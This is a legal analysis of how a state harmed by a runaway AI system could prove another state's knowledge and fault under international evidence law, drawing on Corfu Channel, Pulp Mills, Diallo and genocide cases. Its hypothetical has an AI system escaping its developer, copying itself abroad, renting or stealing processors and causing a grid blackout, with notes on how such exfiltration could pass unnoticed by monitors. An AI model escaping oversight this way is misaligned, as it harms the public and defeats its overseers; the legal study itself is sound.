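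The experts' first report was not entirely conclusive, so the Court sent the Swedish and Dutch officers to Saranda. On the moonless evening of 28 January 1949, they watched from St George's Monastery for a blacked-out motor ship 27 metres long and very low in the water. They could hear the motor at 1,800 metres and see the ship up to about 1,900 metres away. The experts concluded that lookouts must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and Albania kept a normal watch, with binoculars, at Cape Kiephali, Denta Point and the monastery. The British had not proved that there was a post at Denta Point, so the Court relied on the other two, which Albania had acknowledged. It concluded that the minelaying could not have happened without the Albanian government's knowledge.

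The two series of facts support each other. The experts' finding depended on Albania keeping a normal watch, and Albania's own notes, orders and gunfire were the evidence that it did. This evidence of vigilance would have proved much less if nobody could have seen the water from the coast.

The Court then asked whether Albania had known in time. Even if the mines had been laid on the last possible night, Albania could have warned the British warships. A lookout reported them at about one in the afternoon on 22 October, almost two hours before *Saumarez* struck the first mine, but Albania did nothing. The Court held Albania responsible for this omission and later ordered it to pay for the full damage.

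### The dissents

The Court found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, doubted whether indirect evidence could make one state responsible to another, and wrote that "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities." But Judge Azevedo, who also dissented, thought it would go too far for an international court to insist on direct and visual evidence.

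In *Dissenting Opinion by Dr. Ecer*, the Czechoslovak professor whom Albania had appointed to the bench for the case also accepted that indirect evidence could be enough, but only if it allowed a single rational conclusion. If it allowed two, the judge had to choose the one that favoured the accused state, since international law presumes that states behave lawfully. This test is close to the majority's, and Ecer and the majority disagreed mainly about the facts.

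Both dissenters attacked the visibility evidence. Krylov pointed out that the watchers at the monastery had been expecting the test ship and knew exactly when it had left Saranda. The night of the test was calm and clear, and the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery, slightly beyond the distance at which the ship disappeared. Ecer added that a lookout might see ships pass without realising that they were laying mines. The majority can fairly reply that soldiers under orders to report every movement should have reported strange ships that spent two hours off their coast. The objection about the weather is harder to answer, because nobody knew on which night the minelayers had worked and it might have been raining.

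The dissenting judges also offered innocent explanations for Albania's conduct. Krylov thought it unfair to read much into the diplomacy of a new government with no experience of international affairs. Ecer argued that the order Captain Shtino described was meant to prevent a repeat of the shooting in May. He also argued that Albania first learned of the minefield from a British note of 9 December, after it had sent both telegrams, and asked why a guilty Albania had not removed the mines in the three weeks before the British sweep. The majority had no direct evidence against most of these explanations, and relied on how unlikely it was that all of them were true together.

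### Lookout posts in State A

Albania had lookouts, soldiers on a hillside who watched the place where the minelayers worked and had orders to report. State A may have nobody in a comparable position. Suppose again that the system escapes in March, its copies reach B and C in April, and V's grid fails in June. V needs someone in A's government who saw the escape or its consequences before June.

Inspectors are the obvious candidates, but they visit a company only occasionally. If a regulator inspected the developer in February and found that its test environment had an open route to the internet, the inspection report would prove that A knew of the weakness, but not that A knew of the escape in March, when no inspector was in the building.

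A law that obliges developers to report incidents would help V more. If V proved that the developer's staff saw the escape, that the law required them to report it within days, and that the company had reported every earlier incident on time, it would be reasonable to infer that A's officials received a report, even if A refused to produce one. But a company facing ruin has a strong reason not to report this incident. Ecer would have called the possibility that it stayed silent a second rational conclusion, and a court would take it seriously.

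If A has a state institute with access to the model, that institute is probably V's best equivalent to the lookout posts in Corfu Channel. But an institute that tests the model on its own machines in January learns what the model can do, not what happens on the developer's servers two months later. Its staff would resemble the coastguards at the monastery only if they could see the developer's security alerts as they came in. The situation is different when a test goes wrong on the institute's own machines, as some of the British government's tests did in July 2026, because the people running the test work for the state and have the records.

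Cloud providers could be another source of evidence. Luo (2026) points out that they keep customer records and can monitor certain uses and restrict access, but does not claim that they generally owe a duty of due diligence under international law. Because they are private companies, the state does not automatically know what they notice, and the same is true of the developer's engineers. Their observations help V prove a state's knowledge only if there is a channel through which officials would have received them. Such a channel would be especially useful against B and C, where the copies rent or steal processors for weeks.

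### Whether anyone could see an escape

If a model's files total one terabyte and the system sends them out at one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about two hours and 13 minutes, almost exactly as long as the minelaying off Saranda. But the length of an operation matters only if somebody is watching. Lookouts on a hillside can't see data moving through a fibre-optic cable, and a terabyte of encrypted data leaving an AI company may look like an ordinary backup. Ecer's distinction between seeing the ships and seeing the mines fits this case better than it fitted Corfu Channel, because a network engineer could watch the whole transfer without knowing that anything was escaping.

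A court could order an experiment like the one at Saranda. Its experts would send dummy files of the same size out of the developer's network by the same route, and record whether an alarm went off and whether anybody in government heard about it. They should avoid the faults that Krylov found. The staff on duty should not know when the test will happen, and the developer would have to restore the monitoring it had in March, because any improvements since then might catch a transfer that the old monitoring missed. Even a perfect test would show only that an alert watch would probably have caught the escape, so V would still need separate evidence that A kept such a watch.

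Another question is whose knowledge counts. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) warns that the opacity and autonomy of AI make states of mind difficult, and sometimes impossible, to determine. That is less of a problem here, since V has to prove what A's officials knew, and officials leave emails and minutes. But A's institute may use software to watch the developer. If the software raises an alarm that nobody opens until after the blackout, V can prove that A had the information. It would struggle to prove that any person in the government knew, which is what the majority inferred about Albania.

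### What A did after the escape

V will often learn more from A's conduct than from the layout of its monitoring. The best evidence would be an act that makes sense only if A knew. If A's ministries suddenly blocked the network addresses of the copies in May, weeks before the grid failed, it would be hard to think of an innocent reason. The technical investigation may turn up such facts. Delerue (2020), in *The Question of Evidence*, notes that evidence gathered to identify the computers and people behind a cyber operation may also help determine whether they were acting for a state. Such evidence can also prove knowledge. A record in B showing that A's security agency had connected to one of the copies in early May would be close to direct proof.

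A's public statements could play the part of Albania's diplomatic notes. If a minister told parliament in January that the government monitors every advanced model day and night, V's lawyers would certainly quote it. A would have to disown the boast or explain how its monitors missed the escape. (Politicians exaggerate, of course, and a court might believe the less flattering version.)

A's silence after the blackout is weaker evidence. *Cyber Diligence* (Bannelier-Christakis, 2015) emphasises that the Court counted Albania's failure to investigate among the indications of its knowledge, and V can make the same argument if A opens no inquiry while B and C do. But A may be silent for other reasons, such as embarrassment, a wish to protect a valuable company or fear of V's lawsuit. Its silence in July is also poor evidence of what it knew in May. The majority found Albania's silence persuasive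 because there was also evidence from the coast.

When A learned of the escape matters as much as whether it knew. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* draws two prerequisites from the judgment: knowledge of the potential harm and a real possibility of reasonable action. Albania had almost two hours and could see which ships were in danger. A would have up to three months if it learned of the escape in March, but it might not know that V was the likely victim. The Court distinguished a general notice to all shipping, which would have been difficult or impossible if the mines had been laid on the last night, from a direct warning to the approaching ships. Its reasoning suggests that if A had weeks to spare, it should notify everybody, and in particular B and C as soon as it learned that copies were there.

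### Exclusive control and networks

The Court relaxed the method of proof because Albania had exclusive control of its territory. A can reply that it has no such control over a computer network. A private company owns the servers, its engineers may log in from abroad, and the copies are running in other countries by April. V also has its own grid's records and may obtain others from data-centre companies, much as Hugging Face recovered logs from a hijacked program on another company's platform. With those records, V would be better placed to prove its case than the United Kingdom was in 1946.

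V should answer that exclusive control matters because it keeps evidence out of V's reach. However many networks the attack crossed, only A can search the developer's offices, summon its engineers and open the regulator's files. This answer is persuasive on what A's officials knew, since nearly all the evidence about that is in A. It is much less persuasive on what the copies did after they reached B and C, where A may have even less access than V.

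This argument has not always helped claimants before the Court. In its case over the Srebrenica genocide, Bosnia and Herzegovina wanted the Court to infer a lack of diligence from circumstantial evidence, given Serbia's geographical situation. The Court found in 2007 that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, but it relied on documents and on testimony given to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. V should not plan its case around a relaxed method of proof if it can find documentary evidence.

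The strength of the inference also depends on how tightly a government controls its networks. In 2013, American officials doubted that cyberattacks on American energy companies could come from Iran without the government's knowledge, given its tight control over the country's internet. The same reasoning would be much weaker against a government that leaves its networks to private companies and does not read their traffic. On this point, at least, the inference does not penalize a state for respecting privacy.

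B and C have exclusive control of the buildings where the copies run, so V might try the inference against them too. Bannelier-Christakis thinks that a state is unlikely to be liable for an operation that merely passes through its networks, because it has so little time to react, but that the outcome could be different for an attack launched from computers on its territory. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of international law and cyber operations, records that its experts could not agree on whether the duty covers transit states at all. B has far more time to react to copies that sit in its data centres from April to June than to a passing signal, but its government may have had no reason to look at them.

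### A developer that does not know

OpenAI recognised the agents of July 2026 as its own only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. If a developer with complete access to its own logs can miss an escape, V can hardly argue that a ministry in the same city must have noticed it. A would probably make this a main argument in its defence, and the argument is very strong for the weeks just after the escape. The majority in 1949 inferred knowledge because the minelaying was so visible from the shore, whereas an escape may go unseen by anyone.

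A state can also acquire knowledge later. *The responsibility to inspect*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, gives victims' reports as one source of actual knowledge. Japan, in its position on the United Nations' Cyber Policy Portal, treats a credible notification from another state as enough to trigger the duty of due diligence in at least one situation. The notification must concern people on the notified state's territory who receive financial or other support from that state and who may be involved in an operation with serious consequences, such as damage to critical infrastructure. An AI developer partly funded by government grants might fit that description, although Japan was presumably thinking of hackers.

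V also has much less to infer if it notified A, because a dated letter proves what A had been told. But if V first writes to A on the day its grid fails, the letter proves A's knowledge only during the two-week blackout, not that A knew enough beforehand to prevent it. V should therefore look for earlier complaints from anyone, including one from a hospital in B that found a copy of the system on its servers in May and reported it to A's embassy.

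### The state that avoids looking

Albania lost largely because it had watched its coast so closely. If it had posted no lookouts in the hills, the Court would have had little reason to think anybody saw the minelayers. Judge Krylov noticed that the majority's reliance on Albania's special vigilance fit awkwardly with some judges' view that Albania was responsible because it had not been vigilant enough.

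State A's incentive is worse, because a government that sets up an institute, inspects developers and collects incident reports gives V evidence from which to infer what it knew. A government that does none of these things can truthfully say it knew nothing. V would have a stronger case on knowledge against the more careful government, even if the careless one did much more to make the blackout possible.

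The Court refused to presume knowledge from territory, but it gave a partial answer in the same passage. A state on whose territory an act contrary to international law has occurred may have to give an explanation. Neither Albania nor A could simply reply that it did not know what happened or who was responsible. "Up to a certain point", the state may also have to give particulars of how it used its means of information and inquiry.

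V can use this duty before any court is involved. In its first letter, V should ask A when any official heard of the escape and from whom, what the institute could see of the developer's systems, whether the developer filed a report, and what A did on receiving V's complaint. The duty helps with each of the earlier objections. A can question its own officials and developer even if the copies are running abroad. If the developer did not know of the escape, A can at least require it to search its logs and pass on the result. If A replies that it had no inspectors and no reporting rules, V can use that admission to argue that A's measures were inadequate.

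A might raise the same objection to this duty as to the United Nations norm, that a company's accident is not contrary to international law. The 1949 case helps V answer this because the Court never learned who had laid the mines, so it could not have made Albania's obligations depend on the minelayers being agents of a state. ELAC's *Cyber due diligence in international law* (2022), an Oxford study, also interprets the *Corfu Channel* principle on the use of territory as covering some acts that are not internationally wrongful. This reading is sensible, though no court has applied it to a runaway program.

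The larger weakness is that the Court did not say what happens to a state that refuses to explain. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, and did not treat the lack of an explanation as a separate breach. Since territorial control alone does not shift the burden of proof, A's silence cannot prove knowledge unless V has other supporting facts. A could also rely on the phrase "up to a certain point" to withhold trade secrets or intelligence. In the same case, the United Kingdom refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court drew no conclusion against it.

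Even a full and honest explanation may not help V much. The Court referred to the means of inquiry at a state's disposal, so a government that never acquired any can answer briefly. It may have to start an investigation after the blackout, but that will not change what it knew in April. V would then have to rely on what the government should have known. Ireland, for one, accepts that this can satisfy the requirement of knowledge.

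## Who must prove what, and how firmly

A court may hear all of V's evidence and A's explanations and still be unsure what A's officials knew or did. The burden of proof then determines who loses, while the standard of proof determines how sure the judges must be before they accept a fact. V will probably have to argue about both, because some doubt is likely to remain on most of its five links.

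### The party that alleges a fact

In international courts, whoever alleges a fact normally has to prove it. V has to prove that A's regulator failed to supervise the developer. If A answers that thieves stole the model from a well-guarded building, A has to prove the theft. Even if A fails to do so, V must still prove its own case to win.

Argentina tried to reverse the burden of proof in the *Pulp Mills* case, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided in April 2010. Uruguay had authorised a Finnish company to run a large pulp mill on its bank of the river that separates the two countries. Argentina argued that the 1975 treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill was harmless. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden. Argentina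 had to submit its evidence first, and Uruguay had to cooperate by providing any evidence it held that could help the Court.

Argentina lost its pollution claim by eleven votes to three. It had blamed the mill for an algal bloom and extra phosphorus in the water, but phosphorus reached the river from many other sources, and the judges were not satisfied that the mill was the cause. Argentina won its procedural claim by thirteen votes to one, because Uruguay had authorised the mill without first informing the joint river commission. The Court ruled similarly in 2015, when Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment of the risk but produced no evidence of one, and the Court held that it had broken its duty to assess the road's environmental impact. Nicaragua could not prove, however, that the road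 had significantly harmed the river.

In both cases the claimant found it much easier to prove that the other state had skipped a procedure than to prove the damage. V knows its grid failed, so damage should be easier for it to prove, but it may have the same trouble proving the cause. *Pulp Mills* also limits the argument of Druzin and colleagues that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI, because even if that duty exists, V still has to prove what A did about it.

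### Proving that officials did nothing

V's main complaint is that A's officials failed to act, and it is hard to prove that something did not happen. The Court dealt with this problem in November 2010, in a case about a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained him in 1995 and expelled him in 1996. Guinea claimed that Congolese officials had not told him why they were arresting him or that he could ask his consulate for help.

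The Court held that the general rule is not absolute, because the burden depends on the type of fact at issue. A claimant usually cannot prove that a public authority withheld procedural guarantees, whereas an authority that granted them can normally produce documents. The Congo replied that its officials had told Diallo orally about the consulate, but it had no evidence of this, and the Court found against it. Guinea still had to prove its other allegations. It could not substantiate its claim that Diallo had suffered mistreatment and death threats in detention, so that claim failed.

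The Court added that a missing record does not always mean that officials failed to act. Some duties normally produce paperwork and others do not, and documents disappear over time. If A claims that its regulator inspected the developer in February, there ought to be a report, and a court could reasonably hold its absence against A. If A claims that an official telephoned B in May to warn about the copies, there may be no record of the call. (B could at least check whether anybody remembers it.)

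Diallo was one man in custody, and the law gave him specific guarantees. A court might not apply the same reasoning to a regulator's general neglect of an industry. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), where each state accused the other of genocide, the Court saw no reason to reverse the burden of proof and did not require Serbia to prove a negative. V should therefore complain about particular steps that normally leave a record, such as an inspection that A's own law required. *Diallo* will not help V much if V complains only that A "did not take AI safety seriously".

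### Having to answer is not a reversal

The claimant bears the burden of proof even in the gravest cases. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* recalls the Court's holding in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the case over Srebrenica, that "the applicant must establish its case". The article was written during the hearings on The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. A respondent that says nothing may still lose, however. It may object that the claimant is trying to reverse the burden when the claimant is only pressing it for an answer.

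Suppose V obtains an email in which A's regulator cancels its only inspection of the developer. The email makes a prima facie case, meaning that it would be enough if nobody answered it. A would be unwise to stay silent, but the burden of proof is still on V. If A then produces an unsigned report of a later inspection, and the judges cannot decide whether the report is genuine, V loses on that point. If the burden had moved to A, A would lose on the same evidence. Reversing the burden therefore matters only when the judges are undecided, but that could happen often when disks have been wiped and logs are incomplete.

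Some tribunals cause confusion by using the word "shift" for both situations. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, for example, wrote in 1997 that the burden shifts once a claimant has raised a presumption. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ drew inferences from Albania's control of its coast but did not move the burden to Albania. In 2022, however, the court put the burden on Uganda to show that particular injuries in Ituri, a Congolese district Uganda had occupied, did not result from its failures there.

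### Fully conclusive evidence

The ICJ has never published a list of its standards of proof. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), Judge Higgins complained that states knew little beyond the principle that graver charges need stronger evidence. The Court is clearest about the gravest charges. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred, and the same level of proof that the acts were attributable to Serbia.

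The Court also has a separate rule for circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, it said that intent must be the only inference the judges could reasonably draw from a pattern of conduct. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, warns that public debate conflates the standard of proof with this rule of inference. He notes that Bosnia met the bar only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and that neither party met it in the Croatian case. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, May 2026) describes the two requirements as designed to make findings of genocide rare.

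Six months later, on 19 November 2026, the Court made such a finding, holding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has only one paragraph on the burden of proof and one on the standard of proof, but 49 on how much weight to give different kinds of evidence.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, concludes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that the Court kept its high standard and its strict rule of inference but became more flexible in assessing evidence. He sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority had undermined the old tests in practice. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an unofficial guide, the six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were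 each a reasonable explanation of what Myanmar's forces had done, while the majority was "fully convinced" of genocidal intent. Fifteen judges read the same evidence under much the same test and split nine to six, so V's lawyers should not expect to learn from the name of a standard how strong their evidence must be.

The judgment does help V on one point. According to Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but need not be the only intent. He argues that courts should test whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes the claimant's. Suppose A explains that its officials kept quiet in May to protect a valuable company. That could be true even if they knew about the escape.

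The Court also considered the standards of proof that outside investigators had used. EJIL: Talk! recounts that a United Nations fact-finding mission had required only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings. The Court thought this called for some caution, although it found the mission's methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to reports by another United Nations body, which had applied the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If V invites outside experts to examine the copies, it should ask them to state how sure they are of each finding.

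### Clear and convincing evidence

V would have to meet the highest standard if it accused A's government of secretly running the system, and it would need more than a technical match. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching those of mines on board an Iranian vessel. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The serial numbers were good evidence of whose mines they were, but not of who had laid the one that hit the warship. Similarly, a fingerprint match to the developer's model would be good evidence of where the system came from, but not of who was running it.

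For a claim about cross-border damage, V can cite the *Trail Smelter* tribunal. In 1941 it held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if the claimant establishes the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal took this language from US Supreme Court decisions on pollution disputes between American states. The standard is higher than the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) but lower than "fully conclusive" evidence.

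In a separate opinion in *Pulp Mills*, Judge Greenwood argued for a lower standard, under which Argentina had to prove its facts only on the balance of probabilities. He reasoned that a higher standard would make environmental claims almost impossible to win, but he still agreed that Argentina had not proved the pollution. V could adopt his argument, since evidence about a runaway AI system is at least as hard to obtain as evidence about a river.

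### A lower standard for failing to prevent

Courts have good reasons to require less proof that a state was careless than that it deliberately attacked another state. Wrongly finding that A attacked V may provoke sanctions or even armed retaliation, whereas wrongly finding that A's regulator was negligent will probably mean that A has to apologise and pay compensation. Neglect also leaves less evidence, because officials who take no action produce few records of it.

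The Court drew a distinction of this sort in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. It required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, but for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent it, the Court required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. An allegation that a regulator in A missed an inspection is far less serious than a failure to prevent genocide, so the same approach should allow a lower standard.

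Not all the cases point this way. Albania's wrong in *Corfu Channel* was a failure to warn, and the Court still required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. In *Pulp Mills*, it found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence. V should prepare to meet the clear and convincing standard and argue for the balance of probabilities as well.

The Court may also have made a failure to prevent easier to prove by changing what a claimant must show. Milanovic finds one clear departure from earlier cases in the Myanmar judgment, and it concerns the duty to prevent genocide. According to *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026), the Court recognised that a state may breach this duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If a court applied the same idea to AI, V could prove a breach by showing a serious risk, without waiting for its grid to fail.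 But the duty comes from the Genocide Convention, and A would argue that under Article 14(3) there was no breach before the blackout.

### The burden and standard for each link

No court has set standards for a claim like V's, so the third column below is a forecast based on the cases above. It assumes that V accuses A only of failing to prevent the blackout.

| Link | Who carries the burden | Likely standard | Evidence that could meet it |
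|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | V; A if it alleges a theft | Clear and convincing | Model files on a disk in B that match the developer's, with independent transfer records |
| Knowledge | V, although A may have to give an explanation | Clear and convincing; no reasonable doubt if V relies only on inference | An incident report, a dated complaint, or A's blocking of the copies' addresses in May |
| Inadequate measures | V at first; A for steps that it claims to have taken and that normally leave a record | Between the balance of probabilities and clear and convincing | An inspection timetable with no reports to match it, or an unused power to shut the system down |
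| Causal link | V | Unsettled, perhaps the balance of probabilities | Tests of how quickly an order from A would have disabled the copies |
| Extent of damage | V; A if it alleges that V was negligent | Clear and convincing that losses occurred, less for the amount | Grid logs, repair bills and economists' estimates |

The last row follows the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims from the two countries' 1998–2000 war. It required clear and convincing evidence that damage had occurred but accepted less rigorous proof of how much it had cost. This was sensible, since a hospital may be able to prove that it lost power for two weeks even if it cannot price every cancelled operation.

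### Five links at 80%

Suppose the judges think that each of V's five links is 80% likely to be true, and that the links are independent, so that learning about one tells them nothing about the others. The probability that all five are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So V could prove every link fairly well and still have a case that is probably wrong somewhere. For the whole case to be more likely than not, each link would have to be about 87% likely.

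Courts do not multiply like this. They consider each fact separately and, once they have accepted it, treat it as settled. If the judges accept that the copies came from State A, they do not carry the remaining 20% of doubt into their discussion of what A's officials knew. (They don't normally put percentages on facts at all.)

Applying the standard to each fact separately can let a weaker case win and a stronger one lose. If a court requires 75% for each fact, V wins with all five links at 80%, although the whole case is only 33% likely. V loses with four links at 95% and one at 50%, although the whole case is then about 41% likely. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem.

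Courts have two decent defences. The first is that the links in a real case are seldom independent. A single log from the developer might show where the copies came from, when they left and whether anyone told the regulator. If the five links are either all true or all false, the probability that V is right about all of them is 80%.

The other defence is that judges compare explanations. Just Security describes how the Court, in a genocide case, weighs the claimant's account of the evidence against the respondent's. If V's case has five independent links, each 80% likely, V's full account is 33% likely. That is four times as likely as an account in which, say, only the causal link fails, which is about 8% likely. This comparison helps V if A commits itself to one alternative, but a careful respondent will argue only that V must be wrong somewhere.

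A only has to break one link to defeat the claim, so V should spend its money on its weakest link. More evidence on a link that the court already accepts gains V nothing.

### Should the burden move for dangerous AI?

The main reason to reverse the burden is that A and the developer have most of the evidence. They also chose to run the risk and earned the profits or tax revenue from it, whereas V did neither. It seems unfair for V to lose because of doubts that only A can clear up. A reversal would also weaken A's incentive to avoid looking, because A would struggle to prove that its supervision was adequate if it had no inspectors.

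However, reversing the burden of proof would be dangerous if it covered the origin of the system. If twelve states have developers capable of building such a system and only one lost control of it, V could accuse any of the twelve, and might be tempted to choose the richest. The accused state would then have to prove its innocence, which some of the eleven innocent states could not do, particularly if their companies had released open-weight models.

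Even if V has proved the origin, A might have to open intelligence files to show what its officials did not know, or keep intrusive records on every AI company in case a claim arises. Governments that disliked those choices could withdraw their standing declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, and V would then have no court to hear its claim.

These objections are much weaker against a narrower reversal. V would first have to prove that the system came from A and caused the blackout, and A would then have to prove that its supervision had been reasonable. This extends the reasoning of *Diallo* to a larger subject, since A knows what its own regulator did and can usually document it. After *Pulp Mills*, V cannot obtain this reversal from the precautionary principle alone. States could agree to it in a treaty, much as legislators write presumptions into domestic liability statutes, but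 the states with the most AI developers would have the most to lose by signing.

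## Getting and testing evidence the other side holds

Unless states agree to reverse the burden of proof, V needs documents that A and the developer would prefer to withhold. The developer has the training and test logs, the security alerts from March, and any message in which an engineer warned a manager. It may also have the saved weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A's regulator has its inspection reports and its letters to the developer, and A's ministries have the briefings that ministers read. A court could learn from these records whether A knew of the escape in April or only in June.

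### What the Court can ask for

Article 49 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice allows the Court to ask a state's agent (its representative in the case) to produce any document or explain any point, even before the hearings begin. The Court takes "formal note" of any refusal, but it cannot fine the state or search its offices. Article 49 neither requires nor forbids the Court to draw conclusions from a refusal.

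The Court can also appoint its own experts under Article 50, which worked well in *Corfu Channel*. The three naval experts delivered their first report about three weeks after their appointment. Both governments could comment on it, three judges put further questions, and the whole process, including the tests at Saranda, took only eight weeks. But the experts needed Albania's permission to enter. Under Article 44, the Court must apply to the local government when it wants evidence from a particular place. The developer is also not a party to the case, so the Court can get evidence from its offices only through A.

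V should first ask for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders. In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence related to The Gambia's allegations, almost seven years before it gave judgment. V would want a similar order for the weights and logs, because a company may delete routine logs within weeks.

V can't lawfully take the evidence itself. The United Kingdom defended its sweep of the Saranda minefield by arguing that it had to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The International Court of Justice rejected this, partly because only the most powerful states could use such a right. If V's intelligence service broke into the developer's servers and copied the logs, A would cite that ruling. V might still be able to use the copies, since the Court relied on what the unlawful sweep had found, but A would say that V had doctored them. V would have no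 outside witness like the French naval officer whom the British invited to watch their sweep.

### The naval orders and the defence council papers

In the same case, Albania argued that the British warships had come to spy on its coastal defences. The commander of *Volage* had reported that his crew made the most of the chance to study these defences at close range, and he referred to orders called XCU. The Court used Article 49 to request the orders. The British agent refused, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses would not answer questions about them.

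The Court decided that it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events suggested. Two of the four ships had struck mines and none had responded with force, which did not suggest a hostile mission. That argument is reasonable, but the Court also relied on what the British agent and a British commander had told it about the orders, which the judges had never seen. A's agent could likewise assure the Court that the regulator's file contains only routine letters, then decline to produce it.

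In its genocide case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice (2007), Bosnia and Herzegovina wanted the full records of the Supreme Defence Council, which had directed Yugoslavia's armed forces during the war. Serbia had blacked out parts of them, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the Court to demand unredacted copies, and argued that Serbia should bear the burden of proof on some points because it was withholding them. The Court declined to ask for the copies, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions from the redactions, but did not announce any.

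The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented. *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, published by IWPR, a non-profit that reports on conflicts, quotes his regret that the Court had failed to use its power under Article 49. He thought it reasonable to expect that the papers would have shed light on the central questions. Serbia may have had motives other than security. Lawyers quoted in *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, a page on memoria.cat, said Belgrade had asked the criminal tribunal to keep passages secret so that they would not harm its case before the International Court.

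Nine months after the judgment, a book by an ally of Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's wartime leader, printed extracts from the council's transcripts. IWPR's *New Light Shed on Belgrade Role in Bosnian War* (2007) reported that the extracts hinted the Court may have been wrong to clear Serbia of responsibility for the genocide itself. A few extracts cannot prove that, but the Court could have read the whole record before it decided.

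Bosnia's experience suggests that the more evidence V collects itself, the less reason the Court will have to press A for the rest. V should therefore ask for particular documents, such as the developer's incident report from March, and explain which fact each would prove and why nobody else can supply it. V should also watch for investigations inside A, because prosecutors there may be able to force the developer to hand over documents that the Court can only request, much as the criminal tribunal obtained the council's records from Belgrade after two years.

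### How human rights courts respond to silence

Human rights courts have been much tougher on governments that withhold evidence. In *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered the disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran whom armed men had seized in a car park in 1981. Witnesses estimated that 112 to 130 people disappeared in Honduras between 1981 and 1984. The court accepted that indirect evidence was especially important in such cases, because the people who carry out a disappearance try to suppress all information about it. It allowed the Inter-American Commission, which brought the case, to prove its allegations by showing that the government ran or tolerated a practice of disappearances and then linking Velásquez's disappearance to that practice.

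Honduras offered some documents at the preliminary stage but none on the merits. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot use a lack of evidence as a defense if the evidence could only be obtained with the state's help. If the same rule applied to V's claim, A could not refuse to open its regulator's files and then argue that V had failed to prove what was in them.

Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to furnish "all necessary facilities" for the European Court's examination of a case. A state that doesn't cooperate breaches the Convention, whatever the outcome of the rest of the claim, and the court's rules also allow it to draw inferences. In 2014, the court ruled on a case that Georgia had brought over the mass expulsion of Georgians from Russia. Russia had refused to hand over police instructions, saying they were state secrets.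 The court replied that it could have kept the instructions from the public. It found a breach of Article 38 and strongly presumed that Georgia's account of the instructions was credible.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) shows how far this approach goes when a state stops taking part. The case covered the war in Ukraine up to September 2022 and the shooting down of flight MH17, which killed 298 people in 2014. Russia argued its side at the admissibility stage but filed nothing on the merits and did not attend the hearing in June 2024. The court found that Russia had breached Article 38 and that its "deplorable failure" to cooperate had made the court's task unnecessarily difficult (press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses*, 2025).

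The court drew inferences from independent monitors' limited access, but it still required proof beyond reasonable doubt. It relied on a vast body of material from outside Russia, including a United Nations inquiry that had conducted hundreds of interviews. It also made sure that Russia's absence had not prejudiced Russia.

These inferences also did not make up for everything Russia had withheld. The court found that Russia had obstructed the international team investigating the loss of MH17 and had supplied fabricated information. According to the summary at the head of the judgment, this materially affected the team's ability to finish investigating whether senior Russian politicians were involved. V faces a similar problem, because A can hide what its senior officials knew more easily than anything else.

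### Whether the approach carries over

The International Court of Justice could adopt much of this without changing its Statute. Its reasoning about exclusive territorial control in *Corfu Channel* starts from the same idea, and the Inter-American Court cited that judgment when explaining its freedom to weigh evidence. The European cases against Russia also show that a court can draw inferences in disputes between governments.

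But A has good counterarguments. A human rights court protects individuals from a state that may have imprisoned or killed the main witness, and the Inter-American Court thought its flexible approach particularly suited to such cases. V, however, is a state with investigators, allies and an intelligence service. The European Court could also rely on a clear treaty duty, whereas Article 49 only provides for the International Court to take "formal note" of a refusal and does not make the refusal a separate breach.

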